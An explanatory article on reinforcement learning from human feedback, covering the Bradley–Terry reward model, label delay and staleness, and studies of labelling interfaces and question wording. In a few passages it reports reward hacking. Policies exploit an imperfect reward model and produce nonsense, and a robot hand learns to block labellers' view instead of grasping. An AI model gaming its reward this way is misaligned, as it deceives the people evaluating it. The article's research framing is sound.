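# Collecting human feedback for reinforcement learning: interface design, response delay and unreliable labels

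## How human answers become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them, and adjusts itself to get more reward. A programmer has to write the rule that computes the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but hard or impossible for a robot that should clear a table or a chatbot that should give a helpful answer. People who can't write such a rule can usually still look at two attempts and pick the better one. RLHF turns a large number of these choices into a reward that a machine can compute.

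In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues set the pattern that most later work follows. They trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing the agents the true score.

### The training loop

Their system had two neural networks: a policy, which chose the agent's next action from what the agent observed, and a reward model, which scored each step of the agent's behaviour. As the policy acted in the game or simulator, software recorded its behaviour, cut the recording into clips of one to two seconds, and sent pairs of clips to a person called a labeller. The labeller marked one clip as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each such request is called a query, and the recorded answer is its label. The researchers fitted the reward model to all the labels collected so far, and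 a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy to raise its total score from the reward model. Clips of the changed behaviour then went to labellers for comparison. These processes ran in parallel, so the agent did not have to wait for labels.

An agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game, which is too much for people to review, so the reward model scores all of it and labellers see less than 1%. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as when they were trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught one robot to do backflips, for which they had no reward formula, using 900 queries and less than an hour of their own time. Atari was harder. Agents learned a good deal on most of the games from 5,500 human labels, but on Qbert the agent never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing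 to watch.

With a language model the steps stay the same and the objects change. The policy is the language model itself, and labellers compare two or more responses to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, lay out the usual order of work. Developers first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people. To make the reward model they take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer, and put in a layer that produces a single number. They then adjust the policy, written $\pi$, to make this quantity as large as possible:

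$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the policy's response to it, $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the model as it was before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's responses have drifted from the reference policy's, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy can find responses that it scores too highly. Without the penalty, language models often learn to write nonsense, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). Companies usually repeat these steps, and *Deep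 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that production teams keep updating both the comparisons and the reward model.

Human labels are no longer the only source of feedback for training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised February 2026) treats preference training as one part of a longer process, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where software can check the result. Such checks remove the need for a reward model, but *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) limits their use to tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematics and coding. For other tasks, another AI model often compares the answers. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls AI feedback the default and puts its cost at under a cent per prompt, against one to ten dollars or more for a human preference. *Rufus-Air* (2026),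 a training recipe for language models, used an open reward model and collected no new human labels. Lambert adds that leading laboratories still use human preferences and guard them as a competitive advantage. In *Preference Data*, he says it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A label records which option won. To get from there to a number, RLHF borrows a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for data from paired comparisons:

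$$P(A \succ B) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

$P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a labeller prefers option A to option B, $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the rewards of the two options, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. For a video clip, $r(A)$ is the sum of the rewards at every step, and for a language model's response, it is a single score for the whole response.

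Suppose A has a reward of 3 and B has a reward of 2. The difference is 1, $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73, so the formula predicts that 73 labellers in 100 will choose A. Equal rewards give an even split, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

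*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives one justification for using this curve. It assumes that a labeller perceives the worth of each option with some random error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance of picking A is exactly the formula above. A different error distribution gives a different model, and the best-known alternative is Thurstone's, from 1927. If labellers err in this way, they contradict one another, and themselves, mostly on close calls and almost never when one option is far better. Real labellers also make mistakes on easy cases, so Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance of a purely random answer.

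Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the formula gives high probability to the answers people actually gave. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(r) \;=\; -\sum_{(A,B,\mu)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}} \Big[\, \mu(A)\,\log P(A \succ B) \;+\; \mu(B)\,\log P(B \succ A) \,\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of labelled pairs, excluding those the labeller called incomparable, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The label is $\mu$. If the labeller chose A, $\mu(A)$ is 1 and $\mu(B)$ is 0. The values are reversed for a choice of B, and each is one half for a tie. For the same two options, with a predicted 73% chance that the labeller chooses A, a label for A adds $-\log 0.73$, or 0.31, to the loss, and a label for B adds $-\log 0.27$, or 1.31. Training adjusts the rewards gradually to reduce the total loss.

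Suppose that 100 people label this pair, and 73 choose A. The loss is then lowest when the reward difference is about 1. If 95 chose A, it would be lowest at a difference of about 3. If all 100 did, the loss would keep falling as the difference grew, and only the other pairs in the collection or a deliberate limit on the size of the rewards would stop the difference from growing indefinitely. The reward model thus learns *how much* better A is from how often people disagree. When each pair has only one label, as may happen when labels are expensive, the model has to estimate that frequency from similar pairs.

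Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward scale. Liu and colleagues show that adding the same amount to every reward changes none of the predictions, since the differences between rewards stay the same. With a language model, one could even add a different amount for each prompt, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. Comparisons don't determine the scale's unit either, unless one assumes something about the labellers. Kaufmann and colleagues write a labeller's precision as a factor $\beta$ that multiplies the rewards. A labeller with $\beta = 2$ faced with a reward difference of 1 gives the same pattern of answers as a labeller with $\beta = 1$ faced with a difference of 2. To tell these two cases apart, researchers need test questions whose true rewards they already know. They usually set $\beta$ to 1 for everyone.

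### Where the assumptions fail

Fitting this formula to labels means assuming that each labeller has a settled preference, that their answers express it, that one reward function can represent all the labellers, and that the labels describe the policy currently being trained. Each assumption is false to some degree, and most of the practical problems in collecting feedback come from these failures.

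Psychologists have long doubted that people have settled preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), whose work indicates that people often construct a preference while answering, so that it varies with the method of asking and with time. A labeller's answer can change with the wording of the question and with the items seen earlier in the session. Interface design can therefore affect the reward model. If 73% of labellers choose A on one screen layout and 60% on another, the fitted reward difference drops from 1 to 0.4, although the two options haven't changed.

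Even when a labeller has a settled preference, the recorded answer may not reflect it. Labellers get tired, and Casper and colleagues point out that those paid by the example have a reason to rush. Others lack the information they need. In one experiment that the same survey describes, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and it learned to place itself between them and the object instead of reaching for it. Comparisons also don't record how strongly a labeller prefers one option. Casper and colleagues imagine a labeller who always values action A at 1, and who values action B at 10 in 40% of examples but, through oversight, at 0 in the other 60%. B's average value is 4 even with the oversights included, but A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks A higher. When a person reacts to an agent live, a late signal can also attach a sound judgment to the wrong action.

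The formula assumes one shared reward, but people often disagree. Casper and colleagues looked at three well-known language-model projects, which reported agreement of 63% to 77%, either between labellers or between labellers and researchers. The formula treats all of this disagreement as error. Suppose that 73 people firmly want short answers and 27 just as firmly want long ones. Their labels look exactly like those of 100 people who all mildly prefer short answers and sometimes misjudge, so the fitted reward model is the same in both cases. The policy trained on it will lean towards short answers for everybody. More labels of the same kind will not help, because a mixture of different reward functions cannot be recovered from two-way choices without further context; Casper and colleagues cite a 2016 proof of this.

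Labels also go out of date. A reward model is reliable on behaviour similar to what labellers saw, but training pushes the policy towards behaviour they did not see. This mismatch is called staleness, and it gets worse the longer labels take to arrive if training continues in the meantime. Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play the table-tennis game Pong using only comparisons from the beginning of training. These labels captured only part of the goal, and the agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

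### Three kinds of delay

Papers on human feedback use the word "delay" for several intervals that have little to do with one another.

Feedback delay is the time between an agent's action and a watching person's signal about it. If someone watching a robot walk presses a button whenever it stumbles, the robot may have recovered its balance by the time they press it. Software that attaches the signal to the current action will then punish the recovery. This problem mainly affects methods in which people react to behaviour as it happens. It hardly arises when a labeller compares two recorded clips, because the label is tied to the clips.

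Response time is the time between a labeller seeing a query and answering it. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, it averaged three to five seconds, so 700 queries took between 35 minutes and an hour to label.

Label latency is the time between the system issuing a query and receiving the label, including queueing and checking. Kaufmann and colleagues list this "delay between query and feedback observation" among the difficulties of using real people. It can be long even when every labeller is quick. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a data vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks, so a comparison that took a minute to make may sit for days before the next delivery. The buyer needs its training software ready for each batch when it arrives, and Lambert warns that data that does not fit straight into the pipeline often goes stale before anyone uses it.

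## What labellers compare and how they may answer

The design of a query largely determines how long a labeller takes to answer it. A long clip takes longer to judge than a short one, and choosing among four summaries takes longer than choosing between two. A slower query may still be better if its answer gives the reward model more information per minute of work. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback along nine dimensions, four of which bear directly on query design: how much behaviour the feedback covers, whether it judges one behaviour or compares several, how many answers the person can choose from, and whether the person evaluates the behaviour or shows how to improve it.

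### How long a clip should be

Christiano and colleagues chose clips of one to two seconds based on how long people took to judge clips of different lengths. People needed a while just to understand the situation in a very short clip, so shortening it further saved little time and showed them less. For longer clips, judging time grew roughly linearly with length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest length at which this linear growth had begun.

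*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. One label on a two-second clip taught the reward model more than one label on a half-second clip, but less than four labels on half-second clips. Longer clips were probably less helpful per frame because a label only indicates which clip has the larger total reward. If a robot takes a good stride and then stumbles, a label on the whole clip doesn't show which frames were good. Longer clips also give the labeller more context, which often made Atari clips easier to compare.

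Christiano and colleagues tested single frames on the simulated robots, using a program that knew the true reward in place of a human labeller. They concluded that they would have needed many more comparisons to match the results from clips. Akrour and colleagues had asked people in 2012 and 2014 to compare whole attempts at a task. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. They estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25.

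A drawback of short clips is that two clips cut from longer recordings rarely start from the same position. A labeller who sees one robot upright and another already falling may judge the starting positions. Christiano and colleagues concede that this makes the comparisons harder to interpret, although training still worked.

For text, the equivalent decision is how much of a conversation one label covers. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026) describes a public French government website where visitors question two unnamed chatbots side by side. Visitors can vote on the whole conversation or react to single messages, and by February 2026 they had cast more than 250,000 votes. A vote on a long conversation doesn't show which message decided it. A reaction to a single message does identify the message, but it can miss a fault that only appears over several turns, such as a chatbot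 contradicting itself.

### Comparisons, scores and grades

A labeller could also give each clip a mark out of ten. Christiano and colleagues decided against this mainly because people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, especially with the simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) similarly reports that in early experiments with text, people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. This appears in a footnote without figures, so the size of the difference is unclear.

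Comparisons can be easier to learn from even when the scores contain no human error. Christiano and colleagues replaced the labeller with a program that reported each clip's exact total reward, and fitted the reward model to those totals. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than fitting it to comparisons. They think this is because the rewards varied greatly in size, which makes exact totals hard to predict, whereas a comparison only requires getting the order right. On Atari, they had already reduced the rewards to little more than a plus or minus sign, and neither method did consistently better. Ziegler and colleagues found comparisons almost as useful as absolute numbers in tests on synthetic tasks.

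Comparisons don't record whether either option is any good. If two answers to a medical question are both dangerous, the label still records a winner. Termignon and colleagues list factual completeness, long-term usefulness and safety among the qualities that a side-by-side vote can miss.

Many recent datasets therefore ask which response is better and by how much, with grades that run from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways developers have used such grades in training. In the earlier example, A's reward exceeds B's by 1, and a plain label for A adds 0.31 to the loss.

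- The developers of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, subtracted a margin from the reward difference before computing the loss. They tried a margin of 3 for "significantly better", falling to 0 for "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, the same label adds 2.13, and training pushes the two rewards further apart.
- The makers of the HelpSteer2 dataset multiplied the loss by up to 3. A strong preference then counts for as much as three weak ones, but nothing tells the model how large the gap for that pair should be.
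- Others turned each grade into a probability, for example 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest. The loss is then lowest at a reward difference of about 2.9 for the strongest grade and 0.6 for the weakest.

In all three, someone picks the numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues object that none of the methods rests on an account of how people assign grades, and they borrow one from statistics, called ordinal regression. It treats the grades as adjoining intervals on a line of reward differences. The labeller perceives the difference with some random error and reports the interval in which it falls:

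$$P(\text{grade}) \;=\; \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - \Delta) \;-\; \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - \Delta)$$

$\Delta$ is the reward of A minus the reward of B, $\zeta_{\text{lower}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{upper}}$ are the ends of the grade's interval, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose there are five grades, with boundaries at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. For a reward difference of 1, the formula predicts that 27% of labellers will call A much better, 35% slightly better and 20% equal, and the remaining 18% will favour B. Training fits the boundaries along with the rewards. It needs a penalty on the size of both, because otherwise they can grow together without limit once the model puts every training example in the right interval.

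On benchmarks covering chat, reasoning and safety, this method did as well as the older ones or better. It also predicted labellers' grades to within one level about 85% of the time, but this is a lenient test because it accepts "equal" where the labeller said "negligibly better". The formula uses the same boundaries for everybody, so a labeller who says "significantly" where a colleague would say "slightly" still appears to have stronger preferences. Grading also adds a decision to every query. Response time may give some of the same information without that extra decision.

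### Choosing among several options

A labeller has to read an article before judging summaries of it, and the reading takes the same time whether there are two summaries or four. Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed labellers four responses to each prompt and asked for the best. Suppose the prompt takes 60 seconds to read and each response takes 10. A pair then takes 80 seconds and yields one comparison. Four responses take 100 seconds and yield three comparisons, or about 33 seconds each, because the labeller prefers the winner to each of the other three. The choice doesn't show how those three rank against each other. Clips of a robot have no prompt to read, so showing extra clips saves much less time per comparison.

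The formula for a choice among four extends the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{choose } b) \;=\; \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_b$ is the response in question, and the sum runs over all four responses. With only two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again. If one response has a reward of 3 and the other three each have a reward of 2, the best one has a 48% chance of being chosen, compared with 73% against just one of the others. Agreement rates therefore look lower on four-way queries than on pairs. The researchers agreed on about 60% of four-way choices, where random guessing would give 25%.

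Ziegler and colleagues needed few labels to train a language model for two simple goals: continuing stories in a positive tone and continuing them with vivid physical description. They used 5,000 labels for each goal, and each label was a labeller's choice among four continuations. Labellers preferred models trained on 20,000 labels to those trained on 5,000 only 52% to 53% of the time.

A labeller can also compare whole groups of clips. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, built an interface with a circular chart that arranges all the recorded behaviours by similarity. The user picks two groups from the chart, watches the clips, moves or removes any that don't belong, and marks the group that comes closer to the goal. The software turns this judgment into several labelled pairs. For groups of six and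 four clips, it draws six of the 24 possible pairs, so that every clip appears at least once. The researchers had tried using all possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tested this group screen against ordinary pairwise comparison. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward, giving feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each screen. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the group screen in the same time, and 10.8% of these contradicted the robot's true reward, compared with 12.8% from the pairwise screen. The group screen also led to the better policy in seven of the ten sessions, with an average true reward of 1,043 against 648, but with only ten participants that difference was not statistically significant. The participants rated the pairwise screen easier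 to use, and the one who trained the best policy found the group screen more mentally demanding.

The 86.7% figure counts the pairs that the software drew, most of which nobody compared directly. The researchers' simulations show that such pairs are less useful than pairs compared directly. They ran six tasks with simulated labellers, who made either pairwise or groupwise comparisons of material that the software selected. With no limit on the number of preferences, the groupwise labeller supplied an average of 1,209, against 400 for the pairwise labeller, and reached a 41% higher average reward, though the difference was not significant. When both labellers supplied the same number of preferences, the groupwise labeller did significantly worse.

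A third simulated labeller chose its own groups and did better than the pairwise one in both tests, though only the first difference was significant. But it had an unfair advantage because it used the true rewards to pick groups that covered the whole range from bad to good. A real user can only approximate that by looking around the chart. Letting people choose may still help. The usual alternative is for software to pick the pairs for which the predictions of several copies of the reward model differ most, and Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. The chart works best with fewer than 200 behaviours per round, and Kompatscher and colleagues doubt that it would scale to the range of responses a language model can give.

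### Ties, skips and forced choices

Labellers may judge two clips equally good or be unable to compare them. Christiano and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each clip and leave incomparable pairs out of the data. The loss for a tie is lowest, at 0.69, when the two clips' rewards are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1, so training on ties draws the rewards together. Leaving out an incomparable pair wastes the labeller's time but avoids training the reward model to treat the clips as equal when they may not be.

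Ties are useful as long as there are not too many of them. A reward model trained only on ties would learn which behaviours are equally good but not what makes one behaviour better than another. This is a risk in games where points are rare, because most short clips contain no points and a labeller who goes by the score would call them equal. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using clips rather than single frames, and ties never made up a large majority of their simulated labels.

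Ziegler and colleagues had labellers choose one of four responses every time, with no option to mark a tie or skip, so a labeller who saw no difference still had to pick one. Random picks do limited damage. Over 100 random choices between two equally good responses, about half will go each way, and the loss will be lowest near a reward difference of zero, just as with 100 ties. But each label looks like a real preference, so the reward model needs more of them to reach the same result. People who are forced to choose may also fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer text. The errors then all point the same way, and collecting more labels trains the reward model to predict the habitual choice with more confidence.

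In the grading scheme that Afsharrad and colleagues describe, the middle level covers both "about equal" and "unsure which is better". A labeller who can't follow two long proofs may choose it, and that choice will then count in training as evidence that the proofs are equally good. Skipping also has a drawback, since hard pairs drop out of the data and the reward model's scores for them must be extrapolated from easier ones. The simulated labellers of Kompatscher and colleagues skipped whenever the rewards of two groups overlapped heavily. The labeller that chose its own groups tended to pick similar ones, so it skipped more often and produced fewer preferences, but the policies trained on those preferences were at least as good on most tasks.

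### Answers that change the behaviour

Labellers can also say what is wrong with an output or correct it themselves. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents a research tool for comparing different kinds of feedback under the same conditions. Its users can rate behaviour with a slider, drag episodes into order, correct an action, demonstrate the task or mark important features. The software converts all of these into one format for training a reward model, and experimenters can switch each kind on or off.

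*Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025) compared four feedback tools at Apple. In the study, 21 professional designers judged web pages written by a language model. Each designer spent 10.5 minutes with each tool, in random order. With one tool, designers saw two pages and chose the better design. With another, they wrote comments on a single page. A third let them draw boxes on the page and attach a comment to each. With the fourth, they fixed the page in their usual design software.

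The reward model needed pairs of pages, so the researchers converted every answer into a pair. A revised page counted as better than the original. For comments and sketches, a language model rewrote the page's code as the designer had asked, and the new page counted as better than the original. Six members of the research team then picked the better page in each of a sample of pairs, without knowing which was supposed to be better. The researchers also trained a separate page-writing model on each kind of feedback, and the same six people judged the results blind.

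| Answer | Number collected | Researchers picked the same page | Model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking two pages | 1,063 | 49.2% | Worst of the six models tested |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% | No improvement |
| Sketches with comments | 181 | 63.6% | Best of the six |
| Direct revision | 64 | 76.1% | Better than the original model |

Designers made 4.8 rankings a minute but took almost three and a half minutes to make one revision. They spent the same total time on each of the four tools, which makes the comparison fair, and ranking, the fastest, produced the least useful data. Wu and colleagues think sketches beat revisions because designers made nearly three times as many, which made up for their lower quality. Sketching was also quicker than commenting, since designers could draw a box around a button instead of describing where it was. In a further test, the researchers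 trained a newer open model using the reward model built from the 181 sketches, and the judges preferred its pages to those of GPT-5, a much larger commercial model.

The agreement figures exaggerate how bad the rankings were. In the ranking task, both pages came from the same model, and software had already thrown out the weakest three-quarters of its attempts, so designers often chose between two similar pages. They had to choose even when both were poor, and were instructed to pick the better starting point for repairs. The other tools produced pairs of a page and its repaired version, where an outsider has a better chance of spotting the improvement. The evidence is also weaker because the judges belonged to the research team and made only about 27 comparisons between any two models.

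Even so, designers who revise a page differently can both give the reward model valid pairs, whereas designers who rank the same pages differently give it contradictory labels. For example, if two designers notice that a checkout page hides the total price, one may put the price in a bright colour and the other may move it to an empty corner, and both changes yield valid pairs. Revisions can also include designs that the model would hardly ever have produced by itself, while ranking only compares the model's own attempts.

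## How layout, wording and training change the answers

Screen layout, question wording and prior training influence labellers' answers even when they only choose between two options. Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that researchers usually treat the labelling screen as an implementation detail, although it affects label quality and how quickly labels are collected.

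To test whether the screen affects people's answers, researchers randomly assign people to different screens, or have each person use both screens with different queries. Giving one person the same query on both screens would be the most direct test, but that person might remember the first answer and repeat it. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the screen must have changed some people's answers, though researchers can't tell whose from the data.

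### Layouts that point out differences

To compare two long chatbot answers, a labeller has to remember the points in one while looking for their counterparts in the other. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a screen that does some of this matching. The labeller first sees the conversation and the two answers as ordinary text. Pressing a "decompose" button moves the full answers to the outer edges of the screen and opens two lists of short claims between them. The language model GPT-4 writes the claims by splitting each sentence into single pieces of information. For example, it splits a sentence about an actor who has written and directed two short films into one claim about writing them and another about directing them.

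A second model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's question, and less relevant claims appear in paler grey. Lines with keywords connect similar claims in the two lists. When the labeller points at a claim, the screen highlights the matching claim and the source passages for both. The labeller then chooses the more helpful answer, as in other interfaces.

In the main experiment, 160 people recruited online each judged five pairs of answers on this screen and five on a plain side-by-side screen. They agreed with the reference label 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without them, a statistically significant difference. Among the 138 participants who had not rated their certainty at the maximum, the gain was 6.4 percentage points. Judgments took 18 seconds longer on average with the claims.

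The gain is worth the extra 18 seconds only if it saves enough labels. If errors were independent and equally common on every pair, a majority vote would need about twice as many labels from the plain screen to be equally reliable. The slower screen would then save time overall as long as a judgment on the plain screen took more than about 17 seconds. But real errors are probably not independent, since one misleading answer can fool many people. The experiment also used only ten conversations, and Shi and colleagues had removed short answers, pairs that differed greatly in length, and questions that required specialist knowledge.

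"Accuracy" here also means agreement with earlier labellers. The reference labels come from HH-RLHF, a dataset for which crowdworkers chose between chatbot replies for Anthropic, an AI company. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) note in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* that Anthropic found poor average agreement between those crowdworkers and its own researchers. The claims may therefore have helped people choose the better answer, or only the answer that the earlier crowdworkers chose.

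Shi and colleagues also tested which features mattered. They had 36 people make three judgments on each of three versions of the screen. Accuracy was 66.7% (72 of 108 judgments) on the full version, 65.7% (71 of 108) without the connecting lines and 63% (68 of 108) without the grey shading. These differences are too small to show that either feature helps. In simulations where a language model replaced the human labeller, splitting the text helped most when the model's choices were erratic, which is consistent with the larger gain among less certain participants.

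A list of claims doesn't show how well an answer reads as a whole, and Shi and colleagues concede that their screen works poorly for judging tone, style or coherence. The models that prepare the claims can also introduce systematic errors. If the relevance model fades a safety warning to pale grey, many labellers may overlook it, and the reward model will then learn to give such warnings little weight.

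For *FARPLS* (2024), Lyu, Das and colleagues first interviewed 12 people who had compared videos of a robot arm moving a drinks can from a table to a bin. Participants missed small collisions, got bored, and changed their standards as they went along. One considered knocking a can over a serious fault until he saw the robot pick up a fallen can.

Lyu and colleagues then built a screen that shows the two videos side by side, with buttons that replay key moments such as a collision, the pick-up and the release. Charts show where each clip is unusual for the collection, for instance in grip force or the length of the arm's path. The software starts with pairs that differ clearly, so that labellers see the range of behaviour early. After every ten or so queries it repeats an old one, then displays praise if the labeller gives the same answer or a suggestion to rest if the answer has changed.

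Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 21 people to this screen and 21 to a plain one with only the videos and a progress bar. Each person judged 105 different pairs and ten repeats. Self-consistency was 79% on the plain screen and 89% on the new one. On the plain screen, people therefore changed about one answer in five when a query was repeated. Labelling took 1,350 seconds on the plain screen and 1,877 on the new one, or about 12 and 16 seconds per query.

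The display, the choice of pairs and the messages all changed together, so the gain in consistency may not come from the buttons and charts. The messages rewarded people for what the researchers were measuring. The software also chose the pairs for the new screen, while the other group got random ones, so the repeated queries may not have been equally hard. Consistent answers can also be poor, since a labeller who counts collisions because there is a button for them will be consistent even if other faults matter more. Lyu and colleagues did not have enough data to train a reward model and check whether the more consistent answers were better.

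Labellers' confidence did not reliably indicate the quality of their answers. Those on the plain screen contradicted themselves nearly twice as often as those on the new screen, but the difference in their confidence ratings, 4.8 out of 7 against 5.3, was not statistically significant. Many had also overlooked whole aspects of the task, with 18 of the 21 ignoring the robot's power use and 14 ignoring the force of its contact with objects. Shi and colleagues also collected confidence ratings in *DxHF*, but used them only to identify uncertain participants and reported no average for either screen.

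Extra tools can also lower agreement between annotators. Gooding and colleagues worked with six trained annotators at Google who had spent at least six months choosing the best of several summaries. The annotators helped design a new screen, on which clicking a word highlighted it throughout the article and the summaries. Agreement between them fell from 0.59 to 0.46 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The task had also become harder, because annotators now ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked. Lack of practice probably contributed too, since agreement on the last 100 items was higher, at 0.52.

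All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, but one never highlighted a word. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees feel obliged to praise a tool their employer has given them. For the same reason, participants' favourable comments about *DxHF* and *FARPLS* are weaker evidence than the recorded answers.

### Two ways to judge a clip

Even when the interface makes clips easier to follow, labellers can still use different criteria to decide which is better. In a driving game, for example, the player loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin, and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the game. A van starts eight moves from the goal. In clip A, it makes three moves towards the goal. In clip B, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. A labeller could prefer B because it has scored more points so far, or A because the driving is better.

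The first standard, partial return, is the sum of the rewards in a segment $\sigma$, written $R(\sigma)$. Clip A has a partial return of −3, and clip B has −3 + 2 = −1, so B is better by this standard. The version of the Bradley–Terry model that Christiano and colleagues used for clips assumes that labellers judge this way.

The other standard is regret, which measures how far the segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. In a game where every action has a predictable result, it is:

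$$\text{regret}(\sigma) \;=\; V^*(s_{\text{start}}) \;-\; \big[\,R(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\,\big]$$

$V^*(s)$ is the highest total reward the agent can still get from position $s$. At the start, the best plan is to drive straight to the goal, so $V^*$ is 50 − 8 = 42. After clip A, the van is five moves from the goal and can still get 45, so its regret is 42 − (−3 + 45) = 0. After clip B, the van is 11 moves away and can still get 39, so its regret is 42 − (−1 + 39) = 4. Lower regret is better, so clip A is preferred.

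With these numbers and the same reward function, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 12% of labellers will choose A if they go by partial return, but 98% will if they go by regret. So when labellers go by regret and most choose A, software that assumes partial return may wrongly infer that they dislike coins.

The two standards can also differ because of luck. Winning a lottery gives a high partial return, but buying the ticket was a bad decision, and regret counts only the decision. In games of chance, researchers therefore compare each action's expected result with that of the best available action. They can also use a third measure, change in expected return, which includes luck. It equals the reward in the segment plus the best expected total from the segment's end, minus the best expected total from its start.

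These distinctions matter less for most language-model training, which treats a whole response as a single step. They could matter more for conversations or long tasks in which a model takes many steps.

### Steering labellers towards one standard

Researchers usually respond to such a mismatch by looking for a formula that describes labellers better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did the reverse and tried to make labellers fit the formula. They used a delivery game much like the one above. Participants first learned the point values and practised driving, and then compared short clips from the game. The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they steered towards one of the standards, in three ways:

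- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each clip's partial return or regret, with no instruction to use it. This is only possible when the true reward is already known, so it tests whether people can be influenced at all.
- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised choosing clips by it, with feedback. The question changed as well, for example to "which path has the highest score so far?" In a follow-up, people had the same training but then judged clips from a different game, set in space.
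- **Rewording the question.** The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The partial-return group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?" A follow-up used a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. In it, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return.

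The researchers then checked how many answers matched the intended standard. They also split the answers into equal-sized sets, trained a reward model on each set using that standard's formula, and counted how often the resulting policy came close to the best possible score. The table's last column compares this count with the control group's.

| Change | Intended standard | People (steered / control) | Matching answers, control → steered | Significant? | Learned reward |
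|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers shown | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Yes | Better |
| Numbers shown | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Yes | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Yes | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Yes | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | No | Better |
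| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Yes | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | No | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | No | Better |
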